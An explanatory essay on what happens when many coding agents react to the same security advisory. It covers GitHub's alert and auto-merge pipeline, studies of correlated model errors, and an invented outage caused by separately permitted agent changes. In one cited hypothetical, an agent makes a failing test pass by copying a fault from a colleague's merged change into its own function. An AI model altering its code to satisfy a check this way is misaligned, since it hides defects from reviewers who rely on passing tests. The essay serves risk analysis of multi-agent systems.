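# When many coding agents respond to the same security advisory

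## What happens in a repository when a security advisory is published?

Most software consists largely of code that its owners did not write. A repository, which holds a program's source files and their history, uses outside packages, and many thousands of repositories may use the same popular package. When someone finds a flaw in such a package, its maintainers or a security body publish a security advisory, a notice that usually lists the affected versions and, if one exists, a fixed version. Automated systems in all those repositories can react to the same advisory. Some are simple update programs, and others are coding agents, which are language-model systems that read a repository, edit code, run commands and propose changes with some independence. Each agent may have permission for every step it takes, but the steps may together produce a result that no reviewer considered. Well-documented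 incidents show parts of this sequence, but none shows several coding agents producing all of it from a single advisory.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop keeps its code on GitHub, the largest host of software repositories, and uses version 2.4.1 of a package called parselib. By convention, the three numbers stand for major, minor and patch releases. A patch release should only fix problems, a minor release may add features, and a major release may break programs written for the previous major version. An advisory then appears for a serious vulnerability in every parselib version before 2.4.3. The newest release is 2.6.0.

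### From advisory to alert

Software can act on an advisory once it enters the GitHub Advisory Database. Entries come from maintainers who report flaws on GitHub and from outside collections, such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database or the lists kept by the Python and Rust communities. GitHub's reviewers check that the report is valid and link it to a package in a supported registry, a public server from which developers download packages. According to GitHub's description of the format, a finished entry is a structured file with an identifier, a severity level, the range of affected versions and the earliest fixed version. A program can compare that range with a version number without parsing the written description.

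GitHub's reviewers therefore give the first approval in the process. The database also imports unreviewed entries directly from the National Vulnerability Database, but these do not trigger alerts, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts*. A new vulnerability may also take some time to appear in the database.

Dependabot, GitHub's own update bot, sends the alert. An update bot is a rule-based program that proposes new versions of a repository's dependencies, the packages its code relies on; Renovate is another. Dependabot scans the main line of a repository's code when a vulnerability is added to the database and when the repository's dependencies change. Nobody at the shop has touched the code that morning, so the publication alone triggers the alert. The alert links to the affected file and gives the severity and the number of the fixed version. A repository administrator or organisation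 owner has already turned alerts on. From 8 December 2026, GitHub will pause alerts on most repositories that have had no activity for a year, and any upload of new code will turn them back on (GitHub, *Dependabot alerts will pause on inactive repositories*, 2026).

A malware advisory lists no fixed version, because GitHub regards no version of a malicious package as safe and wants users to remove it. GitHub paused malware alerts in 2022, after private packages that shared names with public ones had set off too many false alarms. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) explains that the alerts returned in March 2026 for npm, the main JavaScript registry, but that each organisation or repository has to switch them on. In July GitHub began importing reports from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, which extended coverage to eight package ecosystems,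 according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. Anyone who had already enabled malware alerts got the wider coverage, which included Python by August, without configuring anything, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026).

### The manifest, the lock file and the pull request

Repairing the shop requires editing the files that specify its dependencies. The manifest lists the packages the developers want and the versions they will accept, such as any parselib 2.x from 2.4 upward. The lock file records the exact version of every package in use, including the dependencies of other packages, so that each build installs the same code. The shop's manifest already allows 2.4.3, but its builds will keep installing 2.4.1 until a person or a program updates the lock file.

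If an administrator has enabled security updates, Dependabot does this automatically. It checks whether parselib can move to a fixed version without disrupting the repository's other dependencies, and then opens a pull request. This is a proposed change on a side branch, which people can read line by line and machines can test before anyone merges it into the main branch. Microsoft's *Dependabot security updates* explains that the bot's own account opens the pull request and that the title identifies the vulnerable package. GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* specifies the lowest version that contains the patch, so the shop gets 2.4.3 without the changes introduced in 2.5 and 2.6.

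In npm projects, Dependabot will also raise the version of a parent package, or remove a sub-dependency that the parent no longer needs, if the fix requires it. In other ecosystems, it cannot update an indirect dependency if the parent would also need updating. Some pull requests also include a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs that passed when other public repositories made the same version change. Reviewers who rely on this score are trusting tests written for other programs.

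Whoever enabled security updates gave the bot permission to create the branch and open the pull request. According to Microsoft's instructions, an owner can enable these updates for all existing repositories with one setting and for all future ones with a checkbox. Dependabot's jobs run on GitHub Actions, the platform's service for running scripts, and by default GitHub lets them run even where an organisation has disabled Actions or restricted it by policy.

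### Security updates and version updates

Dependabot also opens version updates, which look much like security updates but respond to a new release rather than an advisory. A version update moves to the latest version, whether or not anything was wrong with the old one. With both features on, the shop could get a security update to parselib 2.4.3 and a separate version update to 2.6.0. Dependabot can bundle several security fixes into one pull request, but it never bundles security updates with version updates.

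Version updates and security updates also differ in timing. By default, Dependabot waits to open a version update until the release has been on its registry for at least three days, but it opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*. GitHub delays version updates because a compromised release can otherwise reach users before anyone has noticed it. No advisory about the release exists at that stage, so it spreads through version updates. The cooldown does not spread out the rush to patch after an advisory, because those patches arrive as security updates.

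### Where coding agents come in

Dependabot follows rules, so it should propose the same change whenever it is given the same advisory and the same dependency files. It doesn't edit the shop's own code, which becomes a problem when the only fix requires a new major version. Suppose the parselib repair existed only in 3.0, and 3.0 had renamed a function that the shop calls in forty places. The new version would break the shop's tests, and the pull request would stay open until somebody rewrote the calls.

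In April 2026, GitHub began letting users assign such cases to coding agents (GitHub, *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*). Someone with write access to the repository opens the alert, selects "Assign to Agent" and picks Copilot (GitHub's own agent), Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Claude and Codex are available only if the repository's settings allow them. The user can add instructions and choose the underlying model, as GitHub's *Viewing and updating Dependabot alerts* explains. The agent analyses the advisory and how the repository uses the package, opens a draft pull request (one marked as not ready to merge), and tries to repair any tests that the update broke. If it finds no fix, it stays assigned to the alert until a user removes it.

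Several agents can take the same alert. Each works independently and opens its own draft, which GitHub presents as a way to compare approaches. When an attacker has compromised a package and no patched version exists, an agent can downgrade it to the last version known to be safe. This seems to conflict slightly with the Advisory Database's position that malware has no safe version. The two probably apply to different cases, since a package built as malware never had a safe version, while a hijacked package had safe versions before the attack. But a malware advisory contains no fixed version, so the agent has to work out which release was the last safe one.

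GitHub warns that the agents' patches can be incomplete, miss edge cases or introduce new issues, and it tells users always to review the pull request before merging. A person therefore normally assigns the agent and later reviews its draft. GitHub also offers an API for managing assignments, so an organisation could automate the first step with a script that assigns each new alert to an agent. Assignments appear in each repository's list of alerts but not in the organisation-wide security overview, so a security manager with four hundred repositories would need another way to count the agents working on parselib.

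Other companies divide the work differently. The vendor Legit Security sells an agent that also does the bot's task, according to Help Net Security's *Legit Security extends automated fixes to vulnerable open-source dependencies* (2026). The agent looks for the smallest version change that removes the vulnerability, regenerates the lock file, scans the dependency again and only then opens a pull request. If the fix needs a new major version, the agent also proposes changes to the customer's code. The second scan does not verify those changes, and the pull request flags them for closer review. GitLab, a rival host, lets security managers turn on agent flows across many projects at once (GitLab, 2026). Its scheduled agents run under service accounts, which are logins that belong to no person and have their own limited permissions. Both descriptions come from vendors' announcements of what their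 products can do, not from measurements of how the fixes turn out.

Agents also encounter advisories less directly. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that since October 2025, GitHub's Copilot coding agent has checked every dependency it adds against the same Advisory Database and attempted a fix when the check flags one. An agent working on an unrelated feature may therefore change what it does because of the parselib advisory. GitHub also teaches users how to automate the triage of Dependabot's pull requests with an agent (Harrison, *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners*, 2026).

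### Checks, approval and merge

An open pull request changes nothing in the shop's main branch. Before it can be merged, it must satisfy the branch protection rules, if an administrator has set any. These rules can require status checks, which are automated tests or scans that report a result on the pull request. A pull request has green checks when all the required ones have passed. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a check also counts as satisfied if a script skipped it or if its result was neutral. Any person or integration with write permission can set a check's status, unless the administrator has tied that check to a particular app. Administrators can bypass the rules by default. Even when every check has run and passed, the results cover only the behaviour for which somebody wrote a test.

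An administrator can separately require one or more approving reviews before a pull request is merged, either from anyone with write permission or from the designated owners of the affected code. But GitHub's documentation also provides a script that approves Dependabot's pull requests automatically. Whoever adds that script to a repository is approving updates in advance, before the new versions exist.

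Auto-merge merges a pull request once the required reviews and checks have passed, without anyone having to click the merge button. An administrator must first allow it for the repository (GitHub, *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available*, 2021). Someone with write permission then turns it on for the individual pull request (GitHub, *Automatically merging a pull request*). A script can also turn it on, and GitHub's sample script does so for patch releases of one named package. Nais, the application platform of Norway's labour and welfare administration, documents a broader rule that auto-merges every Dependabot update short of a major version, and updates to GitHub Actions components even when they are major. Both rules depend on the size of the version change and don't distinguish security updates from version updates, so a team that adopts such a rule to get security patches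 in quickly will also auto-merge routine releases under the same conditions.

GitHub's sample acts only on pull requests from the Dependabot account, so it doesn't cover a coding agent's draft. Someone has to mark the draft as ready and merge it, unless the organisation has written a wider rule. GitHub leaves that choice to its customers. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice-president, discussed agents that repair flaws in a customer's own code. He said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the suggested fixes, while "customers decide what gets merged". Asked about an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight, he answered that GitHub groups the fixes into campaigns and the customer sets the pace. A customer with a broad auto-merge rule decides in advance to merge, without seeing the change.

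### Deployment

The merge puts parselib 2.4.3 into the shop's main branch, but the servers keep running 2.4.1 until a deployment rebuilds and installs the program. In some teams, a person starts the deployment. Others use continuous deployment, in which every merge automatically starts a release, using credentials that an engineer gave the release system during setup. An administrator can also require a successful trial deployment before the merge in a staging environment, a copy of the production system that customers never see. If the shop has no such rule and has turned on alerts, security updates, automatic approval, auto-merge and continuous deployment, the fix can reach customers before anyone who works there has heard of it.

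## Why do separate coding agents act alike and at the same time?

Suppose that, besides the online shop, a bank, a hospital booking service and several thousand other organisations have parselib 2.4.1 in their lock files when the advisory appears. Their agents exchange no messages, yet by the afternoon many of them may have opened nearly the same pull request. This is a correlated response, meaning similar or simultaneous actions by separate agents that share a cause. In this example, the four possible shared causes are the event that starts the agents, the text they read, the models they run on, and the default settings that nobody changed.

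### What sets the timing and what sets the content

Coding agents act at the same time mostly because of what triggers them and how they are set up. A new database entry sets off alerts in all the affected repositories over the same period, and Dependabot's security updates follow at once. If staff assign coding agents by hand, the work spreads over hours or days because some people are busy or asleep. A script that assigns every new alert to an agent removes that spread.

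GitHub's three-day cooldown on version updates does not spread the work out either, because every repository that keeps the default waits the same three days, and a new release becomes eligible in all of them at once. Only a delay that differs between repositories, such as a random one, would spread the updates out.

The agents' changes are similar mainly because they are based on the same advisory. An update bot proposes the fixed version listed there, 2.4.3. A coding agent could choose 2.6.0 or remove parselib, but 2.4.3 is the smallest change that closes the alert, so most agents have the same good reason to pick it. A good advisory should produce this agreement, but the agreement also spreads any error in the entry. If the database listed 2.4.2 by mistake, thousands of repositories could move to a version that was still vulnerable, and any scanner that relied on the same entry would report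 them as fixed.

The choice of model matters more when the advisory doesn't fully specify what to do. If the only fix were in parselib 3.0, for example, the advisory would not include instructions for rewriting the shop's forty calls. A malware advisory does not list a version to move to. Agents that run on the same model are likely to handle such gaps in similar ways.

Default settings also affect what agents do. A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that supplies the model with tools and controls the order of steps. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents try to repair 500 real GitHub issues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and resolved from 168 to 317 issues. Different teams built those entries with different amounts of effort, so the range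 doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Still, two companies that use the same agent product with its default settings probably act more alike than two that share only the model.

The causes can also operate separately. Two organisations with different models but the same advisory and defaults would install the same version at about the same time. If two organisations used the same model but one switched on alerts a week late, their agents might write the same repair a week apart.

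### Correlation without communication

A shared cause is enough to explain thousands of matching pull requests appearing within an hour, even if the agents didn't coordinate. Communication would require information to pass between the agents, either in messages or through something that one writes and another reads, such as a comment on a pull request. Collusion goes further, because the agents would have to act together towards an end that the people they work for, or other parties, would reject. It can be tacit, as when rival sellers keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices without any agreement.

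*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) treats herding, tacit collusion and emergent communication as separate patterns in a scenario about an electricity grid. It defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction between its parts and that nobody can deduce from the parts alone. By that definition, the rush to parselib 2.4.3 is not emergent, because anyone who has watched one agent respond to the advisory can predict what the rest will do. Interaction begins later, for example when one open change passes a fault to another.

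The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because blocking messages between agents would not reduce a correlation that comes from the advisory. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a hidden common factor, a fault that spreads from agent to agent, and agents that react to their peers can all produce the same pattern in aggregate data. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know which agents could reach each other, or to change that deliberately and observe the result.

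### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Similar behavior among agents is a problem mainly when they make the same mistakes, and several groups have measured these shared mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They left out other questions because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in both datasets.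 More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

The same group simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of that gap reflects error, but the firms reached similar decisions without communicating.

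These tasks involved multiple-choice questions and résumés. The closest experiment on code is in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). It repeated a 1986 study in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch decision program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding-agent products running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

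Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Among the rest, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent products failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that encloses them, and the two circles can differ. A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

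Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The human programmers of 1986 shared no language model, yet their failures also overlapped. This suggests that a shared text can lead to the same mistakes whoever reads it, although Ron and colleagues tested only one specification, with one attempt per combination of agent, model and language.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a more varied test, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. Two programs that each fail five of ten tests should therefore share 2.5 failures. The real overlap was about two standard deviations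 above chance, and 3.4 standard deviations above chance on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models. The style of prompt made almost no difference, so two companies that write their own instructions for the same model may gain little independence.

It is unclear whether better coding agents will fail together more often or less. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures. The studies used different measures. Kim and colleagues compared which wrong answer two models chose, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the models' programs failed. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest frontier models.

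The top agents on SWE-bench succeed and fail on many of the same issues, partly because some issues are easier than others. Liu and colleagues found that the ten highest-scoring entries all solved the same 285 issues and all failed on the same 51. Ten independent agents with the same average success rate would have only about 38 successes common to all ten, and almost certainly no common failures. But human annotators had rated the 285 shared successes as quicker to fix than the 51 shared failures, so the overlap doesn't prove that the agents reason alike. The entries date from 2023 to 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

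Agents can also share a type of failure without making the same mistake. *CrossSWE* (2026) is a benchmark of tasks that require matching changes in several repositories. Incompatibility between the repositories was the most common cause of failure for all five models, accounting for 44% of the GPT model's failed attempts and 41% of Claude's.

None of these studies measured how often the same upgrade fails in different repositories, which is what matters most for parselib. They give good reason to expect a positive correlation, but they don't estimate its size.

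### What correlation does to the number of failures

Suppose an organisation has N repositories, each with probability p of failing after an advisory, and the correlation between failures in any two of them is r. If r = 0, a failure in one repository does not change the probability of a failure in another. If r = 1, either all the repositories fail or none do.

The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, does depend on r. Each repository contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds rp(1 − p). The total is:

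Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 240 repositories and a 2% chance of failure in each, the mean number of failures per advisory is 4.8. If failures are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.2. Fewer than one advisory in 500 would cause more than twelve failures, so a team that could handle a dozen broken repositories would rarely fall behind. If the correlation between failures, r, is 0.3, the mean is still 4.8 but the standard deviation is about 18.5. All of these inputs are assumptions.

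A standard deviation nearly four times the mean can arise when most advisories cause no failures and a few cause many. Suppose that about one advisory in sixteen leads to a faulty fix, which breaks each repository with a probability of 31%, and that the other fifteen cause no failures. The average is still 4.8 failures per advisory, but they occur about 75 at a time. A manager who looked back over ten advisories without a failure could easily conclude that automatic merging was safe.

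Many repositories can still fail together in a larger organisation. If failures are independent, the share of repositories that fail approaches 2% as N grows. If they are correlated with r at 0.3, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 7.7 percentage points, however many repositories there are.

### The common-shock argument

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, reach a similar result using the mathematics of bank risk. Lending to many borrowers reduces a bank's exposure to each one, but doesn't protect it from a recession that hits them all. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of AI agents. In one example, software agents that can read, change, merge and deploy code share a model and a deployment pipeline. What hits them all is a poisoned package, or a model update that worsens every agent's judgement.

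In their model, the harm from agent k is:

Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ

The common shock J equals M with a small probability q and zero otherwise. Agent k's exposure to the shock is aₖ, and ξₖ is the harm from its own unrelated mistakes. Over a large fleet, the harm from unrelated mistakes averages out to its mean, μ, but the shock does not average out because it reaches the agents together.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If t is the fraction of outcomes that counts as worst, the expected shortfall of a very large fleet approaches μ + Mq/t, while its expected harm is μ + Mq. In their illustration, M is 1, μ is 0.15, q is 3% and t is 5%, so expected harm is 0.18. Expected shortfall is much higher, at 0.75, because the worst 5% of outcomes include every shock, and so three-fifths of them carry the full harm. A simulation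 with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

The proof requires the shock to have a fixed size and average exposure to settle at one as the fleet grows, so that newer agents are on average no less exposed than older ones. The agents' own mistakes must be independent of each other and of the shock, follow the same distribution and have finite variance. The probability of the shock, q, must also be no greater than the chosen tail probability, which holds here because 3% is less than 5%. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative, and they regard q as nearly impossible to estimate, since an organisation may have seen only one fleet-wide event or none.

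An advisory fits the model only if the response to it causes harm. If parselib 2.4.3 works, the shared response protects every repository at once. If it is faulty, the repositories that install it are highly exposed, and those that don't use parselib are not exposed at all.

### Does it help to mix models?

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model. That would help against a bad model update but much less against a poisoned package, although they give both as examples of a common shock. If parselib 2.4.3 corrupts customers' addresses, agents running on Claude and on an OpenAI model will install the same fault. Using different models also doesn't change when the advisory is published, so the pull requests will still arrive together.

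Mixing models can help when agents have to write code or choose a version themselves. Nogueira and colleagues tested this by running several programs and taking the majority answer. With three programs from the same model, voting delivered 27% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. With programs from different models, it delivered 44%, and five programs did no better than three. Ron and colleagues found a larger practical benefit, with majority votes among three programs cutting average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

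But each repository merges one patch, with no vote across repositories. The shop could get closer to a vote by assigning several agents to the same alert and comparing their drafts, but three matching drafts would be weaker evidence than three independent opinions. Having one agent review another's patch has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct wherever it had made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was often stronger between models from the same company, so a model from a different company is probably a better reviewer.

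Across 240 repositories, mixing models could lower r without any vote, but some repositories would no longer use the best model. In the contest experiment, the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97 when combined, while the better of the two scored 0.98 alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that mixing lowered r from 0.3 to 0.2 but raised the average failure rate from 2% to 3%. The expected number of failures would rise from 4.8 to 7.2, and the standard deviation would still be about 18.5. The organisation would have more failures on average and no less risk of many happening at once. Mixing helps only if the extra models are nearly as good as the best one and make substantially different mistakes.

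Agents may share some risk even if each runs a different model. Nagaraj and Lee consider such a fleet, in which no outside shock harms the agents directly but each agent is influenced by its peers. They assume an agent takes on 10% of its peers' average harm in normal conditions and 60% under stress. Expected harm is then 0.173, and the worst 5% of outcomes average 0.292. Peers could influence a reviewer through Dependabot's compatibility score, which shows how the same update performed in other repositories. Nagaraj and Lee assume the increase under stress and suggest measuring it in experiments with shorter deadlines or conflicting information. For security updates, such an experiment could test whether reviewers rely more on the score when the advisory is urgent.

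## How can steps that are each permitted produce a result nobody approved?

Many agents can cause harm by installing the same faulty fix, but changes can also break a company's systems when none of them is faulty. Two agents can each make a sensible change that passes its repository's checks, and the changes can still fail when they run together.

### A constructed example with 240 services

The company, the library and the events in this example are invented. The company runs 240 services, each with its own repository. Customers reach them through a gateway, a program that receives every outside request and forwards it to the right service. Each request carries a login token from an outside provider. The gateway checks the token's signature and forwards all of its fields, including the customer's number, the provider's name and the expiry time. Inside the service, a library called loginlib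 reads the fields and accepts or rejects the request.

Loginlib 3.4.1 doesn't check which service a token is for, so a token for the company's public forum also opens its billing service. Version 3.4.2 fixes this by requiring a fourth field, "audience", which names the service. The login provider has included that field for a month, but 3.4.1 ignores it. The maintainers publish 3.4.2 as a patch release because no function names or arguments have changed.

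- **10:00.** The advisory appears. It lists 3.4.2 as the fixed version and ends with some general advice, to forward only those token fields that services need.
- **10:02.** A script assigns the alert to a coding agent in each of the 240 repositories. Another agent, which has a standing task to protect the gateway, reads the same advisory.
- **10:08.** The 240 agents have raised the version, and their tests fail because the sample tokens in those tests have only three fields. The agents read the release notes and add the fourth field to the samples. The tests pass.
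- **10:12.** The gateway agent finds three fields in the gateway's documentation and tests. It writes a filter that forwards those three and strips any others. The gateway's tests pass.
- **10:15.** Auto-merge merges the filter, and a deployment installs it. Customers notice nothing, because the services still run 3.4.1.
- **10:20.** Auto-merge merges the 240 upgrades, and their deployments begin.
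- **10:35.** Every service runs 3.4.2, which requires a field that the gateway now removes. Nobody can log in to anything.
- **10:50.** The engineer on call sees 240 services that failed right after a library upgrade, and reverts the upgrade. Logins work again, but the hole is open again too, and its description has been public for nearly an hour.

Removing the filter would have restored logins and kept the fix. But the gateway was forwarding requests without errors, and its last deployment had caused no trouble at the time, so the engineer had little reason to look there.

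Each repository's tests had checked its change against the other side's old behaviour. The services' tests passed sample tokens straight to the library, as if the gateway still forwarded every field. The gateway's tests checked for the three fields that loginlib 3.4.1 uses.

### Who approved what

Several people had given permission for the steps that led to the outage.

| Who | What they approved | What they had in front of them |
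|---|---|---|
| Loginlib's maintainers | Version 3.4.2, with the required field | Their own code and tests |
| The advisory database's reviewers | The entry that lists 3.4.2 as the fix | A report about the flaw |
| The head of security | The assignment script and the gateway agent's task | A general description of both |
| The owners of the 240 repositories | Auto-merge for agents' patch-level security updates with green checks | A rule, months earlier |
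| The gateway's owners | Auto-merge for the gateway agent's changes with green checks | A rule, months earlier |
| The release engineers | A deployment after every merge | The deployment script |

Nobody in the table approved running the filter and the upgrade together. Nobody rejected it either, because no step in the process raised the question. The two changes allow four combinations:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
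|---|---|---|
| **Loginlib 3.4.1** | Logins work, hole open | Logins work, hole open |
| **Loginlib 3.4.2** | Logins work, hole closed | Logins fail |

The services' tests covered only the upgrade and the gateway's tests covered only the filter, so the two first ran together in production, where the combination failed.

A permission covers a single action, such as merging a pull request in one repository. The outcome depends on all the actions by agents and people, and on their order and timing. If the upgrades had gone live before the filter, logins would have failed as soon as the filter took effect, and the engineer would probably have suspected the gateway. If the filter had gone live on Monday and the upgrades had followed over a week, the first service to upgrade would have failed while the other 239 still worked. The permissions would have been the same in both cases, since a rule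 that lets an agent edit the gateway's settings doesn't depend on what 240 other repositories are about to deploy.

### Safe agents and a safe collection of agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They wrote the report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and assume that one organisation controls how all the agents are set up. This makes the claim stronger, since it doesn't depend on rival companies or hostile agents.

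Their report lists six ways such a group can fail. One is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models share a weakness. Another is mixed-motive dynamics, in which each agent pursues a reasonable objective of its own and the group does worse as a result. The login example is closer to what they call deficient theory of mind, in which an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. The gateway agent assumed the services would keep needing three fields, and the service agents assumed the gateway would keep forwarding four.

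One example, even an invented one, is enough to show that individually permitted steps can produce a result nobody approved, but it can't establish how often such failures happen.

Even if the gateway agent had checked whether any service needed the fourth field, as a careful agent would, it would have found nothing wrong. At 10:12, the main branch of every service still contained loginlib 3.4.1, which needs only three fields. To see the problem, the agent would have had to read the open pull requests in 240 other repositories.

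The reply works only under a much stricter definition of safety, in which a safe agent's actions do no harm whatever the other agents do. A collection of such agents is safe by definition, but hardly any agent that can change a gateway or a login library would qualify. Reid and colleagues make their claim about agents that have each passed an assessment alone, which is how agents are usually assessed. They recommend testing agents together, starting in simulation and then gradually exposing real systems to them.

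Code review relies on a similar assumption. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) describes it as the rarely stated belief that a repository is correct when each of its changes is correct. The login example shows the same problem across repositories, since all 241 passed their own tests.

### Three patterns

Permitted steps can combine badly in at least three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

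**The same change happens everywhere at once.** The change may be faulty, as when a parselib release corrupts addresses in every shop that installs it. The malicious release of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, is another example, which the next section describes. A sound change can also do harm if too many services make it at the same time. Suppose that 240 services restart within a minute of each other after an upgrade. Each starts with an empty cache, its store of recently used data, and has to reload that data from the same customer database. The database can easily handle one restart but fails under 240. Restarting the services a few at a time would avoid the failure without changing the code.

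This pattern can occur at a company that runs many services even without an advisory. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 services in production, according to the company's own account, *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (Singer, September 2026). AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merges each month (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). Singer blames the pace of change, not sloppy AI-written code, for the strain on quality. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Spotify's report of an automated dependency upgrade that passed its safety checks, failed after deployment and affected users. That failure involved only one upgrade and isn't evidence that several agents' changes clashed.

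**Different changes can be incompatible.** The filter and the upgrade are one example, and a smaller one can occur inside a single repository. After the parselib advisory, one agent switches to another package and deletes parselib from the manifest. Meanwhile, a second agent's open pull request adds a page that calls parselib. The changes touch different lines, so they merge without a textual conflict, but the new page crashes. Engineers call this a behavioural conflict. Undoing either change fixes the crash, but undoing the first would restore the vulnerable package.

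Even the simpler relations between open changes are hard to see in a list. Powell (2026), in *Triaging Dependabot With a Copilot Canvas*, writes that Dependabot's pull requests are each simple alone but arrive as a queue. GitHub's list doesn't make clear which of them edit the same lock file and will conflict after the first merge, or which alerts have no pull request at all. Powell built a tool that groups Dependabot's pull requests by package, directory or status. The tool would help the owner of one busy repository, but a gateway agent's filter wouldn't appear in it because the filter isn't a Dependabot pull request.

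**Agents react to each other's changes.** Russo gives a hypothetical example from a billing program in which, by specification, a billing period includes its last day. One agent rewrites a helper function and mistakenly leaves out the last day, but the tests for that change check only mid-month dates. A second agent is writing a function that counts the days in a period. After the faulty change merges, the second agent updates its branch, and one of its tests fails because the two functions now disagree. The agent makes the test pass by leaving out the last day in its own function, so both functions now treat March as having 30 days.

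Russo calls this step incorporation, because the second change now contains the fault. Reverting the first change no longer repairs the program, since the new function still returns 30. A third agent that calculates charges from that function can pick up the same error. If the second agent had left its own code alone, its failing test would have passed again once somebody repaired the helper.

Incorporation is plausible, but it has not been shown to be common. Russo tried to measure it by replaying twenty pairs of recorded changes with a fault planted in one of them. He could reconstruct seventeen pairs, and none met the conditions for a valid trial. A basic limitation of the method is that a recorded change cannot respond to a new fault as a working agent can.

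Agents can also undo each other's work repeatedly. In the login example, the engineer's revert puts loginlib 3.4.1 back into 240 lock files. Dependabot finds the vulnerable version there and raises the alert again. The script assigns an agent, the agent upgrades the library, auto-merge merges the upgrade, and logins fail again. If the company also has an agent that reverts the latest deployment whenever logins fail, the services could keep switching between the patched version, which breaks logins, and the vulnerable one. Both agents would be following their instructions, and the cycle would continue until somebody paused one of them or removed the filter.

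### Did the author of the auto-merge rule approve the outage?

One objection is that somebody did approve the outage. The repository owners set a rule to merge security updates that passed their checks, and they knew it would merge changes nobody had read. On this view, they accepted whatever the rule produced.

As the objection says, the owners can't disown the result just because they didn't foresee it. But approving a rule is different from approving an outcome. To approve an outcome, a person must know what it is and have a chance to refuse it. Someone who approves a rule accepts a range of outcomes based on what they expect that range to include. When the owners of the billing service set their rule, the gateway filter didn't exist. They probably expected a bad patch now and then, and relied on their tests to catch most of them.

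The outage also differs from a blank cheque, which one person signs, because it depended on rules that different people had set. Neither rule alone would have caused it. The billing team's rule merged an upgrade that worked with the gateway as it had been that morning. The gateway team's rule merged a filter that worked with the services as they were at 10:15.

The objection is stronger if one executive turned on auto-merge for the whole company. That person controlled all 241 repositories and could have foreseen that simultaneous merges might clash, even if not in this particular way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal responsibility similarly depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. People are not absolutely responsible for what their human agents do or for how their machines fail. The executive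 may therefore be answerable for failing to take precautions without having approved the outage.

Reed and colleagues also explain why foresight is harder with AI agents. In their terms, the user keeps goal autonomy, the power to set an aim, and gives the agent solution autonomy, the power to choose how to reach it. In the example, the head of security set the aim of protecting the gateway, and the agent chose to do so with a filter, which someone who approved the aim may not have thought of.

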